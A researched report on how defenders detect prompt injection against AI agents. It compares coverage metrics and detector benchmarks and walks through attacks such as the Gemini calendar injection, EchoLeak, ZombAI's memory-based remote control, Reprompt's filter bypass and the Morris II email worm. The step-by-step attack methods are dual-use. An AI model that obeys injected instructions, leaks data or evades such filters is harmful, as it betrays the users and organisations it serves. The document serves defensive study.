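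ATLAS offers mitigations rather than detection guidance. In late 2025, its data repository listed no detection strategies or analytics. The technique entries in the July 2026 file give a description, a maturity level and the relevant platforms, but no detection logic, and Cunningham and Dotter mention none among the additions up to April. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defensive methods, doesn't fill the gap for the agent C2 technique, because it connects attacks to defences through the digital objects that both involve, such as files or network connections, and has yet to define any for that technique.

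A mitigation such as limiting an agent's permissions reduces the harm from an injection, but an analyst still needs to know which log to search for signs of one. Some ATLAS entries refer to a matching ATT&CK technique, where a defender can look for detection advice. This works best for the conventional parts of an attack, such as stealing passwords, which attackers do in much the same way whether or not the target uses AI.

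The Secure AI project has also started to provide staged attacks, which a team needs in order to estimate its recall. The first scenarios include prompt injection against company chatbots, with code that lets a team choose which model to attack. Cunningham and Dotter say MITRE plans to connect this work to Caldera, its tool for automating staged intrusions.

### Why a marked technique may mean little

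The simplest way to measure coverage of a technique is to count the detection rules labelled with it. Rule writers usually label each rule with the ATT&CK techniques it is meant to detect. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) uses these labels to count the rules for each technique in four collections: MITRE's own, those of the security companies Elastic and Splunk, and Sigma, a shared collection written in an open format. One rule can count towards several techniques.

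Such a table shows where rule writers have put their effort, but not whether the rules work or whether ten rules for one technique detect ten different things. Labels are also hard to compare between products, because two products may label the same behaviour with different techniques or use the same label for different attacks.

A team can't reach 100% coverage because both catalogues include techniques that leave no trace the victim can see, such as reading a company's papers in a pre-print repository.

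*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes an alternative that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense developed with six member organisations, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike. The title refers to the coloured charts on which teams mark the techniques they cover in green. Feffer points out that two organisations can mark the same technique green even when their abilities differ greatly.

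The alternative first divides each technique into implementations. An implementation is one way of carrying out a technique, distinguished by its steps and its interactions with the system. Feffer's example is the scheduled task, an instruction that makes Windows run a program at a set time. An intruder can create one through the scripting tool PowerShell, by changing the Windows Registry directly, with the schtasks.exe command, or from a task definition in a file. These methods may have the same result, but they leave different traces, so a rule that looks for schtasks.exe would miss a direct change to the Registry.

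Implementation coverage is the share of a technique's known implementations that a team's rules can detect. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two, the coverage is 2/8. A chart based on labels would show the same technique in green, as covered.

To find the implementations, the Center combined the examples in ATT&CK with Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that imitate attacks. It then used a language model to help turn this material into a structured catalogue. A free calculator reads rules in the Sigma format and works out their coverage from the catalogue. So far, its detailed telemetry mapping deals with Windows Security events and Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that records activity on Windows computers. It has no equivalent for an agent's tool calls.

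Implementation coverage is more informative than a label, but it can differ greatly from recall because it gives each implementation equal weight. Suppose that 100 intruders create scheduled tasks, and 90 of them use the two implementations that the company can detect. The company's coverage is 25%, but its recall could be as high as 90%. If only 10 of the intruders used those two, coverage would still be 25%, but recall could be no higher than 10%. The total also includes only known implementations, so discovering a new one lowers the coverage of every team that can't detect it.

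### Robustness and precision

An attacker may later be able to evade a rule that detects an implementation today, so Feffer also measures detection quality. One of its two parts is robustness, which is how hard it is for an attacker to evade or manipulate the signal that a rule relies on. A rule that looks for a particular file name is not very robust, because an attacker can change the name with almost no effort. A rule is more robust if it relies on an interaction with the system that the attacker can hardly avoid.

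Precision is how well the signal distinguishes malicious activity from harmless activity, which is close to the share of alerts that are attacks. The calculator takes it from a "scoring dictionary" instead of counting alerts. The dictionary gives standard values for robustness and precision to each source of telemetry and each field within it. This lets a team score a rule before using it, but standard values can't reflect differences between companies. For example, a rule for commands that administrators use would produce many more false alerts at a software company than at a small law firm.

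Making a detection hard to evade often conflicts with keeping false alerts low. A known malicious file name produces few false alerts, but an attacker can easily change it. An attacker who wants to steal data will find it hard to avoid connecting to an outside server, but harmless programs make such connections all day.

MITRE has tried these measures on real rules, according to summaries on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* page. A case study of 144 Sigma rules that use Windows Security logs found that the rules' ATT&CK labels alone don't show how deep or good the coverage is. A second case study compared Windows detections with the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, and found that high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in implementation coverage, robustness and precision. Volt Typhoon is a demanding test because it relies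 heavily on built-in Windows tools that administrators also use.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls a technique ambiguous if the usual telemetry isn't enough to tell whether the intent behind it is malicious. Many actions of a hijacked agent fit this description. A tool call that reads a contract and another that sends an email look the same whether an employee or a poisoned invoice prompted them. The Center's answer is to collect more context and to choose log sources carefully. It scores each source on six points:

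- Fidelity: how rich and precise the data is.
- Noise: how much data the source generates.
- Timeliness: how soon the data arrives after the activity.
- Robustness: how hard it is for an attacker to evade detection.
- Coverage: how many implementations the source can help to detect.
- Context: how much it helps to establish intent.

The Center lists cost separately, since it differs from team to team.

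### Eight ways to deliver one prompt injection

Prompt injection has no catalogue of implementations comparable to the one for Windows, but it is possible to sketch one from known attacks. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines indirect injection by the content that carries it, such as a document, a tool result, a ticket or a web page.

The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes a flaw in Amazon's coding agent. If a user opened a project containing malicious text and then sent the agent a message, the text could make the agent leak sensitive data. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes attackers who plant configuration files that an agent loads and trusts in every session. It also recounts the WhatsApp attack in the ChainWatch paper. The security company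 Invariant Labs first demonstrated that attack in April 2025, placing malicious instructions in a tool's description.

Companies as well as criminals can send prompt injections. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that the Chinese cloud provider sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described the prompts as part of its anti-abuse measures and said it would stop sending them.

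Together with the attacks in the stage models, this gives eight ways to deliver an indirect injection:

| Where the instructions are | Example |
|---|---|
| Document in a RAG store | The forum post that NVIDIA's example application copies into its database |
| Email or calendar invitation | The invitation that made Google's assistant stream video of the victim |
| Web page | A page that an agent opens while researching a question |
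| Ticket or bug report | The GitHub bug report in one of the ChainWatch scenarios |
| File in a coding project | The malicious project text in the Kiro flaw |
| Description of a tool | The "random fact" tool that redirected WhatsApp messages |
| Agent's configuration file | A planted file that the agent loads in every session |
| Message from an online service | Alibaba Cloud's requests for local data |

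Suppose a company reads about the forum post and writes a rule to flag any document in its RAG store that contains invisible Unicode characters. The company labels the rule "prompt injection", and the technique turns green on its chart. But the rule checks only the first of the eight places, so its implementation coverage is 1/8.

The company could raise its coverage to 8/8 by applying the same rule to the whole context window, where all eight kinds of content end up. The rule would still detect only attacks that use invisible characters. It would miss attacks written in ordinary characters, such as white text on a white page or an instruction in a tool description or configuration file. Users rarely read tool descriptions or configuration files, so an attacker has little reason to make the instruction invisible there.

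Whether this weakness affects the coverage score depends on how the company divides up the technique. Under MITRE's definition, an implementation consists of steps and interactions with the system, which are the same for visible and invisible characters. The improved rule would therefore keep its 8/8, and the weakness would only lower its robustness. If the company counted visible and invisible text as separate implementations, there would be 16, and the improved rule would score 8/16 and the original 1/16. The number of places is debatable too, because an agent usually reads a ticket through a tool, so Salbego's "ticket" and "tool result" overlap. Scores for prompt injection will be hard to compare until somebody publishes a shared list of implementations.

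The rule's precision depends on which invisible characters it looks for. Some are common in harmless text, such as the one that joins several emoji into a single picture and the one that controls how letters connect in Persian. A rule for all invisible characters would raise alerts on both. Attackers who hide whole sentences often use a block of "tag" characters, which have few legitimate uses beyond the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales. A rule for long runs of tag characters would be much more precise, but even easier to avoid.

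Choosing a log source involves a similar compromise. A full record of the context window would score well on the Center's coverage and fidelity measures because it contains every kind of injected text, but it would score badly on noise because the prompt repeats the earlier conversation at each step. The log of a session with 50 tool calls could contain the same invoice dozens of times unless the company stored only the new text.

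Coverage also affects the statistics that companies publish about attacks. SmarterArticles cites a July 2026 report by the security company Check Point, in which detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May and approached 1% of the prompts it observed. The rise could reflect more attacks, but a detector that improved or started to check more kinds of content could also find more injections even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

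A more robust rule, like the one for contracts emailed to unfamiliar addresses, would look at what the agent does after reading the malicious text. An attacker who wanted a contract would find that rule harder to avoid than a search for odd characters. It could also work for all eight ways of delivering the injection, though it would raise false alerts about new suppliers. On a chart based on labels, however, the rule would probably count under Exfiltration, so the box for prompt injection would stay empty even though the company had become better at detecting such attacks.

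## The early stages, from probing to takeover of the model

A rule that detects emailed contracts can only raise an alert near the end of an attack. By then the attacker has usually learned something about the system, placed text in the model's context window and got the model to act on it. An alert at an earlier stage would leave more time to respond, but much of what the attacker does in those stages resembles ordinary use.

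### Reconnaissance

During reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information about an AI system to plan an attack, before the attacker's instructions reach the victim's context window. Public documentation may supply some of this information. To learn the rest, the attacker tries an input, studies the answer or error message, and uses it to choose the next input.

An intruder exploring an ordinary network often scans it for machines and open services. Much of the exploration of a chatbot happens through conversation, so the telemetry consists of prompts, answers, errors and the account behind them. NVIDIA recommends monitoring for unusual inputs and access patterns. But honest users also ask chatbots what they can do, and some try to trick them for fun, so a single odd question is weak evidence of an attack. A series of prompts from one account that tests invisible characters, then image links,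 then error messages would be much stronger evidence.

Some attackers never have to probe the victim's system. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Google's Gemini assistants and tested them all on their own accounts. To attack someone else, they would have needed only that person's email address. Tests on one account showed what was likely to work on others, and only Google could have noticed them. Monitoring for reconnaissance is therefore most useful for applications that a company has built for itself and opened to the public, because an attacker has to probe those directly.

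Promptware reconnaissance, which an injected prompt carries out after entry, seems to be rare. Schneier and colleagues mark it in only one of their 36 incidents and studies, an August 2024 demonstration in which the prompt made the model look for valuable assets and choose its next action accordingly. It is also the only stage for which they found no mitigation in their review of defences.

### Entry of the attacker's content

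Entry, which Schneier and colleagues call initial access, begins when the attacker acts to place content where an application will read it, and ends when that content is in the context window. The content can sit somewhere, such as a mailbox, for a long time before the application loads it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that an attacker can plant instructions weeks before they take effect. A company that deletes its logs after a few days might then be unable to trace the source.

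In an ordinary intrusion, the attacker needs a software flaw or a careless user to get a delivered file to run. An AI application loads the attacker's text as part of its normal work, often because a legitimate user asked a question. The mail server, calendar or document store records the text when it arrives, and the agent's log records it when it is loaded, if the company logs the model's full input. Both records can look normal. NVIDIA suggests watching for spikes in incoming data and for very frequent contributions, which could expose someone flooding a document store but not someone sending one calendar invitation.

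In one version of the calendar attack, Nassi and colleagues used an invitation to open a window in an apartment:

1. The attacker sends an invitation with instructions in its title. Depending on the user's settings, Google Calendar may add it before the user responds.
2. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events. A calendar agent reads the title and passes it to the orchestrator, the model that plans the work and calls on other agents.
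3. The title tells the orchestrator to wait until the user types a word such as "thanks".
4. The user thanks Gemini, and the orchestrator has the Google Home agent open the window.

The delay gets around a safeguard. Gemini's calendar agent can't start other agents, but its output goes to the orchestrator, which can. Schneier and colleagues explain that attackers also use such delays against designs that stop an agent from changing its plan after it reads untrusted content. The instruction takes effect later, when the user sends another message.

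Nassi and colleagues are inconsistent about when the injection happens. They place it at the question about events in a version that made Gemini recommend an investment, but at the "thanks" in the window version. The earlier point fits the definition of entry better, because the title is in the orchestrator's context from step 2 onward. It is also more useful for defence, because a detector that scanned the calendar agent's output could remove the title before the user typed anything else. A rule that compared each tool call only with content from the same turn would miss the connection between the title and the window.

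Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Before they published in August, Google added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect injections.

### How well input detectors perform

An input detector is a classifier, often a small language model, that reads incoming text before the main model does and estimates whether it contains an injection. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "pre-inference" defence. Other defences act while the main model processes the text, or check the model's answer or tool call afterwards.

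In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors on the text that a detector inside an agent has to screen, mostly tool outputs. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two collections of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, and τ-bench covers customer service for a retailer and an airline. The outputs were harmless by construction, so Liu added known attacks and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. A third test, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

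The table shows seven of the detectors. The two false-alarm columns are based on 339 harmless outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks, with each detector at its default threshold. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs. The recall columns use a stricter threshold for each detector, set so that it flags only 1% of harmless items.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmless tasks blocked | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
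|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

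The recall figures come from 432 injected outputs in AgentDojo, 584 in τ-bench and 2,435 in BIPIA. A company that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which catches almost nothing in AgentDojo at the same false-positive rate. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches nearly three-quarters of the AgentDojo injections, but it also flags a fifth of the harmless outputs in that test. One harmless output it flagged with full confidence was a message confirming a password change.

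Liu traces PIGuard's BIPIA result to its training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool outputs. That gave PIGuard no advantage, as it caught 52.1% of the outputs with familiar instructions and 55.8% of those with unfamiliar ones. Horizon-Labs, the best detector in both agent tests, had seen none of the attacks, but its developers had trained it on injections planted in documents and tool responses. Training on the right kind of input seems to matter more than having seen a particular attack.

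False alarms were more predictable than recall. Detectors that flagged many harmless outputs in AgentDojo tended to do the same in τ-bench. A company can therefore learn a lot by running a detector on its own agent's ordinary tool outputs, without needing any attacks.

Liu also gave two general-purpose language models the user's request and each tool output, and asked them whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The models caught between 54% and 78% of injections in the agent tests, fewer than the best specialised detectors.

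Direct input causes a different problem, because honest users also write about prompts and security. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.988 on a test set of 3,918 prompts. But it also flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts chosen from public collections because they mentioned subjects such as security or system prompts. Raising the threshold wouldn't have solved this, because the detector was often highly confident about its mistakes. The result suggests that such a detector would struggle to tell a curious user from an attacker doing reconnaissance, although the 31% doesn't estimate the false-positive rate in ordinary traffic, since Shire and Kim picked these prompts to be difficult.

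Shire and Kim also tested several existing detectors. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports results for some of the same products on RAG content:

| Detector | PIDS-Bench: recall | PIDS-Bench: difficult harmless prompts flagged | RAG test: recall | RAG test: harmless content flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 86% | 22% | 89% | 7% |
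| Llama Guard 3 1B | 42% | 18% | 44% | 46% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 37% | 15% | – | – |
| Prompt Guard (86M) | – | – | 90% | 69% |

The original Prompt Guard flagged most of the harmless RAG content because manuals and how-to guides are full of instructions. Llama Guard's weak results are less surprising, since Meta designed it to detect unsafe content in general.

ProtectAI's classifier looks good in the RAG test and nearly useless in Liu's AgentDojo test. The tests use different thresholds, so their recall figures aren't directly comparable. But even at the classifier's default setting, its false-positive rate is 7% on RAG content, 30% on AgentDojo outputs and 67% on τ-bench outputs, so no single pair of recall and false-positive rates describes how well it works. All of these tests used fixed attacks, and Liu expects recall to be lower against attackers who adapt to the detector.

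### Takeover of the model

Takeover begins when the model's output first follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's or the developer's. NVIDIA calls this the point at which the attacker gains functional control. Ji and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the sequence of tool calls that the attacker wanted. This narrower test is convenient for experiments, but it leaves out attacks that work through the model's answer, such as EchoLeak.

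Hijacking a model is closest to the exploitation stage of an ordinary intrusion, when the attacker's code starts to run. Exploitation may crash a program or start an unexpected one, and security software looks for both. When a model is hijacked, it still produces tokens and the surrounding software still executes its tool calls as usual. The main evidence is a mismatch between the output and the user's request, so NVIDIA advises checking every tool call against that request.

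Such a check would work well against the calendar attack, because a user who says "thanks" doesn't expect the agent to open a window. It would be less effective against the dishonest supplier, whose victim did ask the agent to send an email. Chu points out that actions the agent is authorised to take individually can also cause harm in combination. A check that examines one call at a time could approve all of them.

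During the wait in the calendar attack, the malicious title is in the context window, but the output may give no sign that the model will obey it, so a defender who watches only tool calls would not detect the attack until the last step.

If the model would refuse an injected instruction, the attacker has to jailbreak it. Schneier and colleagues call this step privilege escalation, and they accept that it is unnecessary when the instruction asks for something the model would do anyway.

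Calling a jailbreak privilege escalation is misleading, because a jailbreak doesn't change what the system allows the attacker to do. If an agent has no tool for sending email, persuading its model to ignore its safety training won't provide one. Suwansathit and colleagues describe escalation in OpenClaw that does change what the system allows, for example when an attacker rewrites the rules about which commands the agent may run.

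The name fits better when the model's refusal is the only safeguard. Suppose a shop's chatbot can issue refunds, and only its written instructions tell it which customers qualify. An attacker who gets the model to ignore those instructions has, in effect, gained permission to issue refunds. An eligibility check in the refund software would prevent this.

In the calendar attack, Schneier and colleagues apply "privilege escalation" to the step in which the event title gets Gemini to adopt a new role. Nassi and colleagues apply it to the move from the calendar agent, which can't open windows, to the Home agent, which can. Neither step gave Gemini as a whole a new permission, because the user had already connected it to the window. The first step leaves its trace in the text that the model reads, and the second in the record of agent and tool calls. An alert naming the specific behaviour would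 help an analyst more than one labelled "privilege escalation".

### Where EchoLeak could have been seen

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs developed the attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, before the details became public on June 11, and reported no known attacks on customers.

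The attack began with an email whose instructions read like an ordinary request to the employee, which got them past Microsoft's injection classifier. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It followed the email's instructions and put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's application then tried to load the image, which sent the data out. The request went through a Microsoft Teams service that the application trusted, so the block on unfamiliar websites didn't stop it.

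Researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open a link or an attachment, but the victim still has to ask Copilot a routine question. Nassi and colleagues call their calendar attack, which also depends on a routine question, "1/2-click".

Copilot already had access to the data, so a defender couldn't rely on a refusal as a sign of the attack. The table shows where other evidence could have appeared. It is based on how the attack worked, because Reddy and Gujral used public information and didn't have Microsoft's logs.

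| Event | Possible record | What might stand out |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker tests what Copilot allows | Microsoft's logs, if the attacker uses their own account | Repeated experiments with links and images |
| The email arrives | The company's mail logs | An outside sender, but no malware or attachment |
| Copilot retrieves the email | Copilot's record of its sources | An outside email used alongside internal files |
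| Copilot writes the answer | The text of the answer | An image address that contains company data |
| The application loads the image | Browser or network logs | A request to Teams with another web address inside it |
| Teams contacts the attacker's server | Microsoft's server logs | A request to an unfamiliar site |

Entry was hard to distinguish from normal use, because employees receive outside emails all day and expect Copilot to read them. An alert whenever Copilot combined an outside email with internal files would probably have produced many false positives. Copilot's answer was easier to flag, since a reply about a project rarely needs an image whose address contains confidential text. Reddy and Gujral suggest checking answers for unapproved domains, sensitive data and long random-looking strings. This check has to run before the answer is displayed, because the application loads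 the image immediately. The employee might notice only a broken image, and the email contained an instruction for Copilot not to cite that email as a source.

Sometimes the victim's own telemetry contains no record of the data leaving. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which can read a user's Gmail and browse the web. A crafted email told the agent to find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's web address. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser history and the security software on company computers might not record the request. The user's company might still have found the email, but it would have needed OpenAI's records to see the request.

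## The later stages, from persistence to harm

EchoLeak went from takeover to theft in a single answer. Other attackers want to keep their instructions in the system (persistence), send it new ones (command and control, or C2) or spread them further (lateral movement). Each of these stages usually requires the attacker to make the system do something out of the ordinary, such as saving a web address in its memory or copying a stranger's text into an outgoing email. These actions can leave clearer traces than the arrival of another email.

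### Two kinds of persistence

Persistence means that an attacker's instructions or access survive beyond one exchange or session. Without it, the attacker has to inject the instructions each time. Schneier and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence by how the instructions get back into the context window.

In retrieval-dependent persistence, the attacker's instructions sit in a store that the application searches, such as a mailbox or calendar, and return only when a search finds them. In retrieval-independent persistence, they sit in a memory that the application loads into every conversation, such as ChatGPT's saved memories, so they return no matter what the user asks about.

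The first kind depends partly on luck. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) put a malicious email into test mailboxes built from the archive of the energy company Enron and varied its opening paragraph. When the search returned 70% of a mailbox, the results included the email 77.1% of the time if it opened with Wikipedia's description of Enron, but only 19.5% if it opened with generic congratulations. The results also depended on the software used to compare texts by meaning. With 60% of the mailbox returned, they included the email 57.1% of the time with Google's software and 34.7% with a competitor's. A real assistant would return a far smaller share of a large mailbox, so an attacker would have to match the email closely to what the victim writes about.

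A poisoned email persists without any action by the agent, because the mail server stores it like any other message. Defenders can scan the stored mail for injections and rescan it whenever researchers describe a new attack. With a log of retrievals, they could also see which documents had entered the context window before a suspicious action.

Retrieval-independent persistence requires writing to the agent's memory, and the software can record each write along with what the agent had just read. A rule could raise an alert when an agent saves a memory straight after reading outside content, particularly if the entry contains a web address or a standing instruction instead of a fact about the user. The software could also ask the user to approve each entry. Schneier and colleagues recommend such confirmations but note that people make mistakes when giving them.

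There is more evidence about how well attackers can poison an agent's memory than about how well defenders can detect the poisoning. Chu cites an attack called MINJA that used only ordinary queries to insert malicious records into an agent's memory and succeeded 98.2% of the time. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey, which covers research up to April 2026, tests attacks that carry over from one session to another. Schneier and colleagues rate several defences against persistence for usability, deployment effort and maintenance, but give no detection rates.

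### Remote control of ChatGPT

In ordinary intrusions, a backdoor program contacts the attacker's server for new instructions. With an AI application, the attacker can instead make the model fetch a web page and follow the instructions in its text.

Rehberger demonstrated this on ChatGPT in 2024. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, a post on Rehberger's blog, calls the compromised assistant a "ZombAI". The attack works as follows:

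1. The user has ChatGPT open a GitHub issue, a page where developers report bugs. The issue contains the attacker's instructions.
2. ChatGPT saves an instruction in its long-term memory. At the start of each new conversation, it must add one to a counter and open the GitHub issue with that number.
3. When the user starts a new conversation, ChatGPT loads the memory, opens the next issue and follows the order there.
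4. The attacker sends further orders by creating more numbered issues.

The counter was useful because ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had already opened, so it would have missed any changes to a page with a fixed address. GitHub was a convenient host because it was on the list of websites that one of ChatGPT's safeguards allowed it to open.

In the demonstration, the instructions changed ChatGPT's memories so that it remembered its user as a 102-year-old named Neo, then had it generate a picture based on those memories. The attacker couldn't use GitHub to receive stolen data without access to its server logs. But Rehberger found that ChatGPT could also contact Microsoft's Azure storage service, where customers can read the logs of requests to their own accounts. ChatGPT could therefore leak data by including it in the address of a request to the attacker's account, where the attacker could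 read it in the logs.

A defender with access to the assistant's records could look for several signs. The memory entry contained an order to visit a web address and not to mention the page's contents. ChatGPT opened a page at the start of conversations in which the user had only typed something like "hello", and the issue numbers rose by one each time. A single visit to GitHub would mean little, since developers use it all day, but repeated visits that the user didn't request are better evidence.

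Rehberger reported the attack to OpenAI in early October 2024. One of the recommendations was to ask users to confirm new memories, which would interrupt the attack at persistence, before the attacker had a channel. Another was to turn off automatic tool calls once untrusted content is in the conversation, which would also work against an attacker who never uses the memory.

A separate technique, MITRE's *AI Service Web Interface*, covers ordinary malware that uses a public AI assistant as a relay. The malware opens the assistant's website on an infected computer, prompts the assistant to fetch a page the attacker controls, and reads the attacker's commands from the reply. As with the SesameOp backdoor, the traces are on the infected computer, where a defender could look for a program secretly operating a browser.

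### Whether C2 needs persistence

Schneier and colleagues hold that C2 is possible only after persistence, because an attacker can't keep control of an application that doesn't retain the attacker's instructions after one answer. They add that the application must be able to fetch the attacker's text from the internet. ZombAI meets both conditions, since the memory entry makes ChatGPT fetch each new order. If the argument holds in general, a defender who prevents persistence also prevents C2.

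Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Personal that tests this claim. Schneier and colleagues, who date it to January 2026, count it as the only other case of C2 through prompts in their set of 36 incidents and studies. The victim clicks a link to the real Copilot website, and Copilot runs a prompt contained in the link as if the user had typed it. The prompt is a request to build a web address containing the username, open it and follow the instructions on the page.

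The attacker's server then replies with one request at a time. In Varonis's example, the requests are for the user's local time, then their location, then everything Copilot has learned about them, and finally a summary of their last conversation. Copilot puts each answer into the next address it opens. The example follows a fixed list, but the server could choose each request based on earlier answers. Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from web addresses, but it applied only to the first request, so the attacker told Copilot to do everything twice.

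Reprompt saves nothing in Copilot's long-term memory. The exchange continues after the victim closes the chat, because the session stays active, but the attacker has no access to the next session. Schneier and colleagues call this "session-scoped" persistence. However, they define persistence as survival both beyond a single run of the model and across different sessions, and Reprompt meets only the first condition.

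The claim is therefore true only in a weak sense. An instruction must last long enough to make the application fetch the next command, but it doesn't have to outlast the session. A company that monitored memory writes to prevent C2 would have detected ZombAI but missed Reprompt.

Monitoring tools on the user's side could detect this attack, though Varonis argues that they can't catch the theft because the later orders come from the attacker's server. The published prompt tells Copilot to obey whatever the address returns and to try again if something blocks it. A mail filter that decoded the link could flag those words, even though it couldn't tell which data the attacker would request. Microsoft could also have seen a series of requests to one unfamiliar site, with more personal information in each address.

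Microsoft has fixed Reprompt, which did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot. In June 2026, Varonis reported a similar attack, SearchLeak, on that product's search function. Neither Varonis nor Embrace The Red reports testing a detector for this stage. The injection detectors described earlier could scan each fetched page, but results on documents or emails don't show how well they would recognise an instruction such as "replace this word with the user's location".

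Some attackers use a prompt injection only to get ordinary malware onto a computer, and the malware then contacts their server. Schneier and colleagues don't count this as C2 through prompts. Conventional security software can look for the malware and its connections, but clearing the agent's memory won't remove it.

### The Morris II email worm

Schneier and colleagues distinguish lateral movement between agents or applications on one device from movement between devices. The calendar attack on Gemini is an example of the first kind, because a calendar entry led to actions by the Home agent and Zoom. Movement between devices can turn one successful injection into many.

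Cohen and colleagues named their worm Morris II after the internet worm of 1988. It targets email assistants that store incoming messages and use RAG to draft new ones:

1. The attacker emails the first victim, whose assistant adds the message to its store.
2. The victim later asks the assistant to draft an email or a reply, and the assistant retrieves the malicious message along with others.
3. The message gets the model to copy the malicious text into the draft and to add up to 20 pieces of private information from the other emails.
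4. The victim sends the draft. The recipient's assistant stores it, and the process begins again.

The malicious text has three parts: a jailbreak, an order to copy the text, and an order to do harm. The email can start with harmless text that helps the search find it. The attacker needs only the first victim's email address, but can't choose who receives the later messages or collect the stolen data. Cohen and colleagues suggest embarrassment, spam, and propaganda as motives.

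The researchers tested the worm on an assistant they had built, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and the mailboxes of 20 Enron employees. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails, about one in five replies or expanded drafts contained both a perfect copy of the malicious text and some private data. The rate was lower when the assistant wrote an email from a subject line alone, because the search found the worm less often.

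The one-in-five figure probably overstates the risk for a normal mailbox. Each test mailbox held only about 100 emails, so the assistant was reading roughly a fifth of it. But Cohen and colleagues counted only exact copies, and a slightly altered copy could still spread.

Once the assistant had retrieved the worm, more than 90% of attempts to copy it succeeded at each of the first 11 steps from one user to the next, regardless of how many emails were in the context. After 20 steps, copying still succeeded almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The stolen data was less reliable. In a test that asked only for email addresses, the model made up about a quarter of those in the output.

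Sources disagree about how fast such a worm would spread. The abstract of *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a later conference version, reports "super-linear" growth, with each assistant compromising 20 more within one to three days. In their essay on promptware, Schneier and colleagues call the growth "sublinear", although one of them, Ben Nassi, also worked on the worm. In practice, the speed would depend on how many emails people send with such assistants and how carefully they read the drafts. An attacker can make the copied instructions invisible, but the user could still see the list of private information.

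According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the experiments show that such a worm is feasible but do not show that one has spread through public email systems. The models tested are also old. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) found that the prompt still worked on Falcon3, a model from December 2024, but this is little evidence about the models of late 2026. Researchers have continued to build worms for agents in controlled settings, as in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026). The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) is a different kind of threat, because it uses a language model as the attacker's tool to work out how to break into ordinary computers.

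### How well the worm detector works

Morris II has to copy itself, so Cohen and colleagues built a detector, the Virtual Donkey, that looks for copied text. It compares each draft with every email in the model's context and measures the overlap in three ways. It then feeds the highest score on each measure into a simple statistical model to decide whether to alert the user. The detector runs before the user sends the email, so an alert can still prevent the spread.

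In the main result, the detector caught every worm while flagging 1.5% of harmless drafts. Cohen and colleagues trained and tested it on the same worm and the same collection of mailboxes. The table adds results for other conditions from the paper's appendix. The last column uses a threshold low enough to catch every worm in that test.

| Test | Worms caught, default threshold | Harmless drafts flagged, default threshold | Harmless drafts flagged when catching every worm |
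|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, original worm | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Worm that makes the assistant write like a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Worm that adds a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Worm that advertises a shop | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Worms with 20 other jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Hillary Clinton's emails, original worm | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

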